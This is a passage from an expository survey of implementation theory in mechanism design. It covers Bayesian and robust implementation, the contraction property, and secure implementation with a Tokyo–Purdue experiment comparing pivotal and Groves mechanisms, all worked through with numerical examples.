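2. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 15 and may buy the item for 6. If he refuses, a coin toss decides who gets it. The seller receives 15 if his choice fits her report, and pays 15 if it doesn't.

As before, the buyer accepts the counter-offer only if the item is worth 14. The seller's payoffs are then:

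| | Buyer reports "high" | Buyer reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **Worth 14, seller reports "high"** | 14 | 21 |
| **Worth 14, seller reports "low"** | −9 | 10 |
| **Worth 10, seller reports "high"** | 14 | −10 |
| **Worth 10, seller reports "low"** | 20 | 10 |

Honesty is best for the seller whatever the buyer reports. Once the buyer expects her to be honest, he should be honest too, since lying about a good item would leave him with −7 instead of 0. These margins are large enough that honesty remains best even if the seller has a small doubt. She can't let the buyer's report override her own signal, because she hasn't heard his report yet.

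Chen, Holden and colleagues prove that mechanisms of this type can fully implement any social choice function under initial rationalizability, which assumes that players are rational and expect one another to be rational when the game begins, but doesn't restrict what they believe after a surprise. They also prove that the mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information. This robustness can't cover every kind of doubt, because the 2012 theorem also applies to two-stage mechanisms. If the seller's disagreement could persuade the buyer that a good item was worth only 10, he would refuse the counter-offer, she would pay the fine, and both might settle on "low" again. The design works best when each agent is sure of his own preferences.

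### Price and choose

The sisters who inherited a firm used a sequential mechanism with two moves, in which Sophia priced the options and Victoria chose one. Echenique and Núñez (2022), in *Price & Choose*, prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this mechanism is efficient. Sophia sets prices that leave Victoria indifferent between all the options, since otherwise Sophia could charge a little more for the one Victoria chooses. If Victoria chose an option that was worse for Sophia, Sophia could slightly cut the price of the one she prefers, and Victoria would switch to it. So in equilibrium Victoria must choose the option that Sophia likes best at those prices. Because Victoria's payoff is the same for every option, this is also the option with the highest total value. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) applies the idea to sharing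 risk. It points out that agents in Moore and Repullo's general mechanism may fail to agree on which of several acceptable outcomes to announce, whereas in its own mechanism the last mover picks one.

Funaki and colleagues note that the 2012 criticism concerns finite and countable mechanisms, while Sophia can choose from a continuum of prices. This is a weak defence, since Aghion and colleagues expect their result to extend to larger mechanisms under a closely related solution concept. Echenique and Núñez's own robustness result doesn't answer the criticism either, because it concerns players whose choices are slightly suboptimal rather than players who are unsure of the state.

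A better defence is that the second mover only has to know her own preferences. In the earlier example, Sophia paid Victoria 2 for selling and charged her 2 for keeping the firm, which was worth 4 to Victoria. If Sophia is unsure how much the firm is worth to Victoria, she can raise both amounts to 2.10. Victoria will then agree to sell unless keeping the firm is worth more than 4.20 to her, and Sophia pays only 0.10 more.

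Price and choose doesn't let the designer decide how the sisters share the gains. Victoria gets only the average of what the options are worth to her, which is 2, while Sophia gets 4. Funaki and colleagues change this by letting Victoria reject the prices and take her favourite option for free. Sophia must therefore offer her 4 to make a sale, and keeps 2.

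## Designs for agents with private information

So far the agents have all known the state, or have been almost certain of it. But bidders in an auction rarely know what their rivals would pay, and colleagues may not know how hard the others find a task. In such settings each agent knows only his own type, and a state is a list of all the agents' types. Each agent also has beliefs about the others' types, and these beliefs may depend on his own type. The solution concept becomes Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where each type's message must be best on average given these beliefs.

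Agents who don't know the state can't agree to report a particular false one, but they can agree on a deception, a plan that specifies which type each agent will imitate for every type he might be. If the designer asks everyone for their type and applies the social choice function *f*, a deception α changes the outcome in state *t* from *f*(*t*) to *f*(α(*t*)).

### A deception that pays everyone

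Suppose a manager has a job for two workers, Nina and Omar. Each knows privately whether they would find the work easy or hard, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other would find it the same. The manager wants a quota of 10 from each if both find it easy, and 6 if both find it hard. If they differ, they can't keep the same pace, and she would rather give the job to another team. The outcomes are worth this much to each worker:

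| | Quota of 10 | Quota of 6 | Another team gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finds the work easy** | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| **Finds the work hard** | −2 | 6 | 0 |

The manager asks both workers for their types and follows her rule. Suppose Omar is honest. If Nina finds the work easy, she expects 4.5 from saying so (a 90 per cent chance of 5) and 0.8 from saying "hard". If she finds it hard, she expects 5.4 from honesty and −0.2 from lying. Omar is in the same position, so honesty is an equilibrium. But both workers always saying "hard" is also an equilibrium, because a worker who says "easy" alone loses the job for both of them and gets 0 instead of 8 or 6. This deception makes both workers better off than honesty would, whatever their types, and the manager never gets her high quota.

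She can't break it by changing what happens when the reports conflict, because honest workers of different types also send conflicting reports. She needs an extra message, and it is enough to offer one to Nina:

| | Omar says "easy" | Omar says "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| **Nina says "easy"** | both get a quota of 10 | another team gets the job |
| **Nina says "hard"** | another team gets the job | both get a quota of 6 |
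| **Nina objects** | Omar works alone, quota of 10 | Nina works alone, quota of 8 and 2 more in pay |

A worker without work gets 0. With the same costs per unit as in the earlier quota example, Nina's special deal is worth 8.5 to her if she finds the work easy and 4 if she finds it hard. Iterated dominance now leaves only honesty:

- If Omar finds the work hard, saying "hard" is better for him whatever Nina does.
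- If Nina finds it hard, she expects Omar to say "hard" too, and the low quota is worth more to her than the special deal. If she finds it easy, there is still at least a 10 per cent chance that Omar says "hard". Objecting then gives her 8.5 instead of 8 and otherwise costs her nothing compared with saying "hard", so she never says "hard".
- If Omar finds it easy, he is 90 per cent sure that Nina does too and will therefore say "easy" or object. Either way he gets 5 by saying "easy" and nothing by saying "hard", so he is honest.
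- If Nina finds it easy, she now expects 4.5 from saying so and 0.85 from objecting.

*Implementation with Incomplete Information in Exchange Economies* (Srivastava and Palfrey, 1989) gives an example of the same kind, in which an indirect mechanism fully implements the rule although every equivalent direct mechanism has several equilibrium outcomes. A designer who wants full implementation therefore can't consider only direct mechanisms.

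### Incentive compatibility, monotonicity and closure

By the revelation principle, incentive compatibility is necessary. It is harder to satisfy when agents have private information, because someone who lies about his own tastes may not contradict anyone else's report. Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, who started this line of work in 1986, avoided the difficulty by studying economies in which the other agents together always know what any one agent knows. They also found a second necessary condition, now called Bayesian monotonicity, which is the counterpart of Maskin monotonicity.

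Suppose a deception α leads to a wrong outcome in some state. Bayesian monotonicity then requires that some type *t*ᵢ of some agent *i*, and some other rule *y*, satisfy

> *U*ᵢ(*y*∘α | *t*ᵢ) > *U*ᵢ(*f*∘α | *t*ᵢ), and
>
> *U*ᵢ(*f* | *t*′ᵢ) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*y*\* | *t*′ᵢ) for every type *t*′ᵢ of agent *i*.

*U*ᵢ is the expected payoff of the type after the bar, and *f*∘α is what *f* produces when the agents use the deception. The rule *y*\* is what *y* produces when the others are honest and agent *i* reports αᵢ(*t*ᵢ), the type that *t*ᵢ imitates, whatever his real type is. The first line means that type *t*ᵢ would gain by having *y* replace *f* while the others keep lying. The second means that none of agent *i*'s types would gain from *y*\* replacing *f* if the others were honest. The second line has to cover every type because the designer can't see which one is objecting.

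Nina's objection meets both requirements. When both workers always say "hard", objecting gives her 8.5 instead of 8 if she finds the work easy. If Omar were honest, objecting would give her 0.85 instead of 4.5 if she finds the work easy, and 3.6 instead of 5.4 if she finds it hard.

The proof that the condition is necessary follows Maskin's. Suppose the agents play the good equilibrium of a mechanism that fully implements *f*, except that each type sends the message of the type he imitates. If the outcome is wrong, this can't be an equilibrium, so some type gains by sending a different message. Let *y* be the rule that this message produces when it replaces the imitated type's message in the good equilibrium. No type of that agent can prefer *y* to *f* when the others are honest, because he would then deviate from the good equilibrium.

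Closure matters only if the designer accepts more than one rule. Suppose she accepts "everyone drives on the left" and "everyone drives on the right", and the drivers all know whether it is summer or winter. They can play one equilibrium in summer and the other in winter, so she must also accept a rule that switches sides with the season. *A Note on Jackson's Theorems in Bayesian Implementation* (Saglam, 2008) shows that every goal satisfies closure exactly when the possible states meet a "connection" condition. Nina and Omar's four states meet it because no public fact divides them into separate groups.

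Srivastava and Palfrey proved that incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity are necessary for full implementation in exchange economies, and that with three or more agents a slightly stronger form of incentive compatibility makes them sufficient. Jackson (1991), in *Bayesian Implementation*, instead slightly strengthened the definition of Bayesian monotonicity, which made the necessary and sufficient conditions the same. With three or more agents in an economic environment, a mechanism can fully implement a goal if and only if the goal satisfies closure, incentive compatibility and this version of monotonicity. His theorem also allows people to care about what others consume. For settings such as voting, he gave a sufficient condition that combines monotonicity with no-veto power, and an example showing that satisfying the two separately is not enough.

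Kunimoto and Serrano (2020) find that a designer who accepts several rules and assumes only rationalizable play needs a strictly weaker incentive condition than the usual one. The two conditions coincide when she accepts a single rule.

Bayesian monotonicity can rule out ordinary goals. Suppose four people each have a dollar, always want more money, and face three possible states. Two of them always know the state. The other two recognise state 1 but can't tell state 2 from state 3. One of these two thinks state 2 is three times as likely as state 3, and the other thinks the reverse, so both would like to bet. The designer wants to let these two bet in states 2 and 3 and have everyone keep their dollar in state 1.

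The designer can make honesty an equilibrium by taking everyone's money if the two informed people contradict each other. But suppose all four always act as if the state were 1. Anyone who objects must ask for a division that gives him more money. He would want that division just as much if the state really were 1, so the designer can't grant such requests without spoiling the honest equilibrium. Without lotteries, no mechanism can fully implement any rule that divides the money differently in state 1 than in another state.

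Since the condition depends on beliefs, changing what agents know can help the designer. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024) gives an example of a goal that no mechanism can fully implement until the agents receive a noisy signal about one another's types.

### Coming close when types are private

Virtual implementation removes most of this difficulty. In a second 1992 paper, Abreu and Matsushima extended their sliced-report mechanism to agents with private information. It works for incentive-compatible goals that also satisfy a condition called measurability, provided the designer can impose small punishments.

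To check measurability, the designer sorts each agent's types in rounds. The first round separates two types if they rank some pair of fixed lotteries differently, as Nina's two types do. The second round adds lotteries that depend on how the first round sorted the other agents. Suppose a supervisor, Pia, cares only about money but sometimes learns that Nina finds the work easy. Pia ranks fixed lotteries the same way whether or not she has learned this, so the first round leaves her two types together. The second round separates them, because only the informed Pia would bet heavily that Nina belongs to the "easy" group. The rounds continue until one separates no more types. A goal is measurable if it treats types that are still together at the end the same way.

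In a finite mechanism, if the sorting never separates two types, the same messages survive iterated dominance for both, so the designer can't tell them apart. If agents' types differ only in their beliefs about one another, the first round of sorting separates none of them, which leaves the agents nothing to bet on in the second.

Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, assumed Bayesian equilibrium instead of iterated dominance and showed that incentive compatibility is necessary for virtual implementation. It is also sufficient when combined with incentive consistency, a condition that every social choice function satisfies under standard assumptions. His result allows infinitely many types. He also gives an example of a function that the designer can implement exactly in Bayesian equilibrium but can't even approximate through iterated dominance. However, Artemov, Kunimoto and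 Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, point out that implementing such functions requires integer games or similar devices, which are open to Jackson's objection.

In 2005, Roberto Serrano and Rajiv Vohra found a weaker necessary condition, which showed that neither measurability nor incentive consistency is strictly necessary. Every goal satisfies the weaker condition if no two types of the same agent have the same ranking of all fixed lotteries, which is true of almost all preferences with at least three outcomes. In the betting example, it is enough that each person's attitude to risk differs a little from state to state.

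### When the designer doesn't know what agents believe

All these results assume that the designer knows the agents' beliefs. If Nina and Omar each thought the other only 50 per cent likely to share their type, a worker who found the job easy would expect 2.5 from honesty and 4 from lying, and honesty would no longer be an equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, argue that the classic theory assumes the designer knows more than she would in practice, and that its complicated mechanisms exploit this knowledge in implausible ways. They ask instead for robust implementation, in which every rationalizable message leads to the desired outcome whatever the agents believe about one another's types, one another's beliefs, and so on.

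In a robust mechanism, honesty must be best whatever the other agents' types are, not just on average. The goal must therefore be ex post incentive compatible, which means that an agent who expects the others to be honest would still want to be honest after learning their types. Robust full implementation requires the strict form, in which every lie makes the agent worse off. The manager's rule fails this test, since if Nina found the work easy but knew that Omar found it hard, she would say "hard". If each agent's preferences depend only on the agent's own type, strict ex post incentive compatibility makes honesty strictly dominant, so full implementation follows. Full implementation is harder when values are interdependent, meaning that one agent's information affects what another wants.

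Bergemann and Morris illustrate it with a public good. Suppose *I* landowners along a river must decide how high to build a flood barrier. Each has a private estimate of the danger, a number θᵢ between 0 and 1. The others' estimates also tell him something, so an extra metre is worth

> θᵢ + γ Σ θⱼ (summing over the other landowners *j*)

to landowner *i*, where the weight γ is zero or more. A barrier of *x* metres costs *x*²/2, so the best height is 1 + γ(*I* − 1) times the sum of all the estimates. The designer asks for the estimates, builds to the best height for the reports *r*, and charges landowner *i*

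> (1 + γ(*I* − 1)) × (γ*r*ᵢ Σ *r*ⱼ + *r*ᵢ²/2).

With these charges the goal is strictly ex post incentive compatible for every γ. But landowner *i* may doubt that the others are honest. Leaving out the common factor 1 + γ(*I* − 1), his payoff is

> (θᵢ + γ Σ θⱼ)(*r*ᵢ + Σ *r*ⱼ) − γ*r*ᵢ Σ *r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to *r*ᵢ to zero gives his best report:

> *r*ᵢ = θᵢ + γ Σ (θⱼ − *r*ⱼ).

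He tries to offset the others' lies. If γ is 0.25 and he thinks they have overstated the danger by 0.4 in total, he understates it by 0.1.

Now eliminate reports round by round. At the start, any report might be wrong by as much as 1. The other *I* − 1 landowners together might be wrong by *I* − 1, so nobody has a reason to misreport by more than γ(*I* − 1). Once everyone knows this, the others' total error is at most γ(*I* − 1)², and nobody has a reason to misreport by more than (γ(*I* − 1))². After *k* rounds the largest possible lie is (γ(*I* − 1))ᵏ, which shrinks to zero only if

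> γ < 1/(*I* − 1).

With three landowners and a weight of 0.25, the largest remaining lie halves in each round of elimination and is below 0.001 after ten rounds, but with five landowners and the same weight it stays at 1, so elimination removes no reports.

A cleverer mechanism wouldn't help. Suppose there are three landowners, the weight is 0.5, and each landowner is convinced that the other two both have estimates of 1 minus his own. A landowner with an estimate of 0.2 then values an extra metre at 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1, and one with an estimate of 0.9 values it at 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. Every other estimate also gives a value of 1. Since landowners with different estimates have the same preferences, a message that makes sense for one makes sense for all of them, and no designer can tell them apart. Bergemann and Morris construct similar beliefs whenever the weight γ is at least 1/(*I* − 1).

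Their general theorem replaces the bound with what they call the contraction property. Let *h*ᵢ be a number that sums up how everyone's types affect agent *i*'s preferences, such as the value of an extra metre. For every possible pattern of lies, there must be some agent *i* with a type θᵢ and a lie θ′ᵢ such that

> θᵢ − θ′ᵢ and *h*ᵢ(θ) − *h*ᵢ(θ′) have the same sign,

whatever the others' true types and whatever lies the pattern lets them tell. An agent who understates his own type is then sure that the reports as a whole understate his value, so he wants to move his report towards the truth. If the goal is also strictly ex post incentive compatible, the designer only has to ask for types. If either condition fails, no mechanism works, apart from integer games and the like, which the theorem excludes. The theorem requires such a summary number to exist and the goal to respond to every agent's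 type.

Bergemann and Morris (2011) found that, for goals in general, ex post incentive compatibility and a robust version of Bayesian monotonicity are necessary and almost sufficient for implementation. Their analysis allows the designer to use integer games.

### What the bound means for large groups

With 11 landowners, each neighbour's estimate must have less than a tenth of the weight of one's own, and with 101, less than a hundredth. Equivalently, γ(*I* − 1) < 1, so everyone else's information together must matter less to an agent than his own. If each landowner cares about the average of the others' estimates, γ falls as the group grows, and the condition holds in a group of any size as long as that average counts for less than his own estimate. If each new member's information matters as much as the last one's, γ stays constant and the condition fails once the group is large enough.

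When the weights differ between agents, the matrix of their absolute values, with zeros on the diagonal, must have a largest eigenvalue below 1. With two agents, the product of the two absolute values must be below 1. One agent can give the other's information twice the weight of his own, provided the other agent gives the first one's information less than half the weight of her own.

A team whose members all want the same thing has γ = 1 and fails the test if it has two or more members. Such a team automatically satisfies ex post incentive compatibility, since nobody gains by misleading people who share his aims. But a member who expects his colleagues to exaggerate will understate his own information to compensate, and the rules cannot prevent him from expecting this.

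A robust version of virtual implementation, which accepts a small chance of error, still requires the contraction property. It relaxes only the requirement that ex post incentive compatibility be strict. This is useful in single-object auctions, where a small change in a bid usually doesn't affect the outcome, so honesty is only weakly optimal.

The beliefs that make the design fail are odd. The landowner at 0.2 is certain that his neighbours are at 0.8, while a landowner at 0.8 is certain that both of his are at 0.2, and in a group of three they can't all be right. Bergemann and Morris report that if agents' beliefs all come from one shared probability distribution (a common prior), every equilibrium in the public-good example gives the right outcome for any γ between 0 and 1, however large the group. So the bound applies to groups whose members may hold incompatible views of one another.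 But with negative weights a common prior doesn't help, because agents then want to exaggerate when others do.

Ex post incentive compatibility is a strong requirement. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues found in 2006 that when each agent's information has several dimensions, the only rules that meet it are generally those that ignore the information. Symmetric settings can be exceptions, and Bergemann and Morris give an example with two public goods.

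### Partial knowledge of beliefs

A designer usually knows something about what agents believe, though not everything. Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta showed in 2017 how she can use such knowledge to choose payments that weaken the effect of one agent's lies on another's incentives. Suppose she knows only that every landowner, whatever his own estimate, expects the others' estimates to average 0.5. She can then replace the reports Σ *r*ⱼ in his charge with their expected total, (*I* − 1)/2. His best report becomes

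> *r*ᵢ = θᵢ + γ(his expected total of the others' estimates − (*I* − 1)/2) = θᵢ.

A landowner's best report no longer depends on what the others report, so he is honest even if he thinks they are lying. This works for any weight and any number of landowners, but it requires each landowner to expect an average of 0.5. With 11 landowners and a weight of 0.5, someone who expects an average of 0.52 overstates his estimate by 0.1.

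The mechanism for Nina and Omar also has some slack of this kind. The manager doesn't need the exact figure of 90 per cent. The same elimination works if each worker thinks the other is more than about 63 per cent likely, but not certain, to share their type, and if both know this about each other.

Artemov and colleagues assume that the designer knows a finite list of beliefs that each agent might hold about the others' types, but nothing about his beliefs about beliefs. Each agent reports his type and which belief he holds. When there are at least three outcomes, the designer can virtually implement any goal that is incentive compatible for all the beliefs on the list, in almost every environment. *Robust Virtual Implementation with Almost Complete Information* (Kunimoto, 2013) summarises a later version, which gives exact conditions for the case where the designer can shift payoffs between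 agents. Kunimoto uses it to show that with three or more agents who are almost certain of the state, the designer can virtually implement every social choice function. By accepting a little error, she avoids the fragility of the exact sequential mechanisms.

The two camps disagree about what goes wrong without such a list. Bergemann and Morris think that virtual implementation looked easy only because the designer could infer preferences from beliefs. Artemov and colleagues reply that it fails only in the rare case where agents' beliefs make all types want exactly the same things. That exact case is indeed rare, but when types want nearly the same things, only tiny differences in expected payoff separate them, and a designer who relies on those differences needs agents who notice and act on them.

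### One good equilibrium is not enough if the model is slightly wrong

A designer who accepts partial implementation may still want the good equilibrium to survive small errors in her model of the agents' beliefs. In 2012, Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux called this continuous implementation and showed that it requires full implementation.

The manager's original rule, without the objection, shows why. A worker who finds the job hard says "hard" whatever the other does. Suppose Omar finds it easy but is convinced that Nina finds it hard. He says "hard" to get the low quota. Now suppose Nina finds it easy and has the usual 90 per cent belief that Omar does too, but thinks that if he does, he is convinced that she finds it hard. She expects him to say "hard" either way, so she says it too. So does an Omar who finds it easy and expects Nina to think this way, and so on up the chain. Each worker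 in the chain differs from an ordinary one only at a more remote level of beliefs about beliefs, yet all of them say "hard" in every equilibrium. However small an error the manager allows for, some workers within that margin will not be honest.

Oury and Tercieux proved that if agents know the state, only Maskin monotonic goals pass this test. With private information, a goal passes only if some mechanism fully implements it in rationalizable strategies, and it is sure to pass if that mechanism is finite. Nina's right to object gives the manager such a mechanism. Honesty is then the only rationalizable behaviour, so workers whose beliefs are close enough to the ones the manager assumed will also be honest.

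## Bad equilibria in mechanisms where honesty is a dominant strategy

A designer who doesn't know what agents believe can try to make honesty a dominant strategy, so that their beliefs no longer matter. Such mechanisms can have bad Nash equilibria, although Serrano gives the standard view that they are robust because it is clear what each agent will do. Strategy-proofness requires only that an agent never does better by lying than by telling the truth. If some lies leave the agent no worse off, a set of lies can be best replies to one another.

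### The wrong bidder wins

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 7 to Carla and 5 to David, as in an example from *Secure Implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2003). Suppose also that Carla wins ties. Carla's bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays if she does. She wants to win at any price below 7 and lose at any price above it, and bidding 7 achieves both. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy. If both bidders are honest, Carla wins and pays 5.

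Now suppose David bids 10 and Carla bids 0. David gets the painting for nothing and can't do better. Carla could win by bidding 10 or more, but she would then pay 10 for a painting worth 7 to her. These bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium, although the painting goes to the person who values it less and the seller earns nothing. David also wins in equilibrium whenever he bids at least 7 and Carla bids at most 5.

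Voting has the same problem. Suppose three colleagues each name an office temperature and the middle one is chosen. Honesty is a dominant strategy if each of them likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to name 25 degrees, even if they would all prefer 20, because nobody can change the result alone. The same is true of any other temperature.

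### Secure implementation

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, propose a stricter standard. A mechanism securely implements a social choice function *f* if in every state:

- there is an equilibrium in dominant strategies that gives the desired outcome, and
- every Nash equilibrium gives the desired outcome.

They prove that this is possible if and only if *f* is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property. That property concerns true preferences *u* and reports *r*, where *r*₋ᵢ stands for the reports of everyone except agent *i*:

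> if *u*ᵢ(*f*(*r*)) = *u*ᵢ(*f*(*u*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ)) for every agent *i*, then *f*(*r*) = *f*(*u*).

In words, if no agent would gain or lose by switching alone from his report to the truth, the reports must already give the right outcome. The name comes from the rectangle that two agents' true and false reports form. In the auction it looks like this:

| | David bids 5 (honest) | David bids 10 |
|---|---|---|
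| **Carla bids 7 (honest)** | Carla wins and pays 5 | David wins and pays 7 |
| **Carla bids 0** | David wins and pays 0 | David wins and pays 0 |

In the lower right corner, Carla still loses and pays nothing if she alone switches to her honest bid, and David still wins and pays nothing if he alone switches to his. Both are indifferent, so the rectangular property requires the lower right and upper left corners to have the same outcome. Their outcomes differ, so no mechanism can securely implement this auction's outcomes.

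To see why the property is necessary, suppose a mechanism securely implements *f*, and each agent, whose true type is *u*ᵢ, plays a dominant strategy for type *r*ᵢ. The outcome is *f*(*r*). An agent who switches to a dominant strategy for his true type gets *f*(*u*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ), and no other switch gives him a better outcome. If every agent is indifferent between *f*(*r*) and the outcome of his own switch, the original strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so secure implementation requires *f*(*r*) to equal *f*(*u*).

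Strategy-proofness and the rectangular property are also sufficient for secure implementation. When *f* is strategy-proof and the designer asks agents to report their preferences, the truth is always a best reply, so in any Nash equilibrium each agent's report is exactly as good for him as the truth. The rectangular property then guarantees the outcome that *f* selects for the true preferences. So a designer who wants secure implementation has to consider only direct mechanisms, unlike one who wants full implementation in Bayesian equilibrium.

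Saijo and colleagues also extend the result to mixed strategies and to agents with private information. The same direct mechanism works whatever the agents believe about one another, as long as each agent's preferences depend only on his own type.

### Which rules are secure

A rule is non-bossy if no agent can change the outcome without affecting his own payoff. Every securely implementable rule is non-bossy, so the second-price auction is ruled out, because a losing bidder can change what the winner pays. But a non-bossy rule can still have bad equilibria. In the office vote, a colleague who changes the temperature always cares about the change, yet three colleagues can still be stuck at 25 degrees.

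Secure rules exist when the decision is continuous and the designer can use payments. Suppose two neighbours must decide how many hours a day to heat their building. The first would like 12 hours and the second 17, and each loses the square of the difference between the actual hours *y* and their ideal. The best compromise is the average. The designer asks both for their ideal, sets *y* to the average of the reports *r*₁ and *r*₂, and charges each neighbour the loss that the other's report implies. The first neighbour's payoff is then

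> −(*y* − 12)² − (*y* − *r*₂)² = −[(*r*₁ − 12)² + (*r*₂ − 12)²]/2.

His own report appears only in the first square on the right, so his best choice is 12 whatever his neighbour reports. A lie of two hours always leaves him 2 worse off. Honesty is strictly dominant, and honest reporting is the only equilibrium.

This is an example of a Groves mechanism, which pays each agent the total value that the others report for the decision, minus the decision's cost, plus an amount that his own report can't affect. Each agent then wants the decision with the highest total value. Every Groves mechanism is secure when agents have single-peaked preferences over a continuous public good, as the neighbours do.

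Honesty doesn't have to be strictly dominant for a rule to be secure. Suppose a Groves mechanism divides a cake among several people. Someone who wants cake so little that he gets none can exaggerate slightly and still get none. This lie is harmless if it doesn't change anyone's payment, which the designer can ensure by making the extra amount in each payment a constant. But the rule stops being secure if one person can want cake so much that he should get all of it. Then, in some equilibria, one person can greatly exaggerate and take the whole cake while the others claim to want almost none.

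Serial cost sharing, in which nobody's bill depends on how much the heavier users consume, is secure when people choose how much of a divisible good to buy, but not when they decide whether to build a single indivisible facility. Suppose a facility costs 6 and is worth 5 to one person and 4 to another. If both are honest, they build it and pay 3 each. But if both claim it is worth nothing to them, it isn't built, and neither gains by changing their claim because they would have to pay the full 6 alone.

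Saijo and colleagues prove that this failure is general. If a project must be either built or not, and agents may value it at any positive or negative amount, no securely implementable goal always picks the option with the higher total value, even if the designer can run a deficit. This is because two agents can each understate their value so heavily that the other's honesty wouldn't get the project built. If both value a bridge at 5 and report −20, one honest report raises the total only to −15.

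Without payments, the results are worse even for continuous decisions. When voters have single-peaked preferences over points on a line, every securely implementable social choice function is dictatorial over the points it can select. A goal that accepts several outcomes can avoid dictatorship, but it must sometimes accept one that is not Pareto optimal. For example, a designer can let every voter veto a change to the status quo. This rule is secure only because the designer also accepts the status quo when everyone prefers the change.

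### The 2006 experiment

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) tested whether security matters in practice by comparing a secure Groves mechanism with the pivotal mechanism, which is strategy-proof but not secure. In the pivotal mechanism, two people report what a project is worth to them, and the designer builds it if their reports sum to at least zero. A person whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the other's reported loss.

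The project was worth −6 to one subject and 8 to the other, so they should have built it. Each could choose from 25 reports. Of the 625 possible pairs of reports, 327 were Nash equilibria, and in 165 of these the project wasn't built. Some of these bad equilibria were also tempting, because they left the subjects with more in total than honesty did. If both were honest, the first subject lost 6, and the second gained 8 but paid a tax of 6, so together they lost 4. If they reported −15 and 0, nobody paid anything and both ended up with zero.

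The secure mechanism had the same payoffs as the heating example, apart from scale and rounding. Reports were whole numbers from 0 to 24. Rounding made honesty only weakly dominant, but honest reporting was still the only Nash equilibrium.

Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure implementation"), describe the experiment in detail. Eighty subjects took part, half in Tokyo and half at Purdue University in the United States. Each used one of the two mechanisms for eight rounds in Tokyo or ten at Purdue, with a different partner every time. To avoid confusion over the rules, the experimenters showed subjects only tables of payoffs. Each mechanism produced 180 pairs of choices:

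| | Pivotal mechanism | Secure mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Both played a dominant strategy** | 90 | 146 |
| **Another equilibrium, right decision** | 60 | none exists |
| **Another equilibrium, wrong decision** | 1 | none exists |
| **Not an equilibrium** | 29 | 34 |

Both subjects played a dominant strategy in 81 per cent of pairs under the secure mechanism, but in only 50 per cent under the pivotal one. If anything, the comparison favours the pivotal mechanism, because rounding to whole numbers gave each subject two dominant strategies there instead of one. Under the secure mechanism the deviations were scattered, and no pair of wrong reports occurred more than three times. Under the pivotal mechanism, two thirds of the deviations were other equilibria. The project failed in 30 of the 180 pairs, nearly always because the subjects had not reached any equilibrium.

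The experiment can't show whether the extra equilibria themselves caused the difference. Lying usually lowered a subject's payoff under the secure mechanism but often didn't under the pivotal mechanism, so subjects there had less reason to look for the dominant strategy. This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because extra equilibria exist only where some lies don't lower the liar's payoff. The payoff tables also made the choice easier than it would be outside a laboratory. Saijo and Yamato conclude that a mechanism that fails under these conditions will probably fail elsewhere, but that one that succeeds still needs to be tested with its actual rules.

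### Would anyone play a dominated strategy?

One might object that the bad equilibria are implausible because they use weakly dominated strategies, which a cautious bidder has no reason to play. If David bids 10, Carla does no worse by bidding 0 than by bidding 7, but she would miss a bargain if he bid 3. David would lose money by bidding 10 if Carla bid 8.

The experiment contradicts the premise of this objection but partly supports its conclusion. In half the pairs under the pivotal mechanism, at least one subject played a dominated strategy, even though the subjects could see the payoffs. Yet only one pair in 180 reached a bad equilibrium. This may be partly because a bad equilibrium in two-person mechanisms like these requires both people to abandon their dominant strategies. Carla gets the painting if David bids 5 and she plays any best reply, or if she bids 7 and he plays any best reply.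 One person can therefore bid far from their true value without harming the outcome, as long as the other is honest and the dishonest bid is a best reply.

Repeated play could make bad equilibria more of a threat. Suppose Carla meets David every week and he always bids 10. She earns nothing whether she bids 0 or 7, so experience gives her no reason to go back to bidding honestly. Saijo and Yamato argue that in the pivotal mechanism, any learning process that can settle at a Nash equilibrium may get stuck at a bad one. They expect people to learn honesty quickly in their secure mechanism, because every report more than one step from the truth is strictly dominated and honesty is the best reply to the reports that remain.

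The data provide little evidence about this risk. By the later rounds, about 90 per cent of pairs under the pivotal mechanism were playing some equilibrium, almost always a good one. But subjects changed partners each round and played at most ten rounds, so no pair could settle into a bad equilibrium through repeated play. The objection is more convincing when strangers meet briefly than when the same few bidders meet for years and can learn to expect one another's bids.

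### Recognising a dominant strategy

People may also fail to be honest because they don't realise that honesty is dominant. To deal with this, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter condition in 2017, obvious strategy-proofness, which requires honesty to be obviously dominant. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where an agent could first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

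In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Suppose Carla values the item at 7. If she leaves when the price is 4, she gets nothing, and she can do no worse by staying until it reaches 7. She can't gain by staying longer than that. She can work this out without thinking about David's plans. In a sealed second-price auction, a bid of 7 might earn her nothing, while a bid of 8 would earn her 7 if David bids 0. To see that 7 is still the better bid, she has to compare the two bids separately for each bid David might make. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) cites a 1987 experiment in which people rarely bid their values in second-price auctions but dropped out of English auctions at prices close to their values.

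Obvious strategy-proofness doesn't remove bad equilibria. In the English auction, David can plan to stay until the price reaches 10, and Carla can leave at once because she would lose anyway. Security doesn't make honesty obvious either. In the heating example, an honest neighbour does worse when the other reports 24 than a slightly dishonest one does when the other reports 12.

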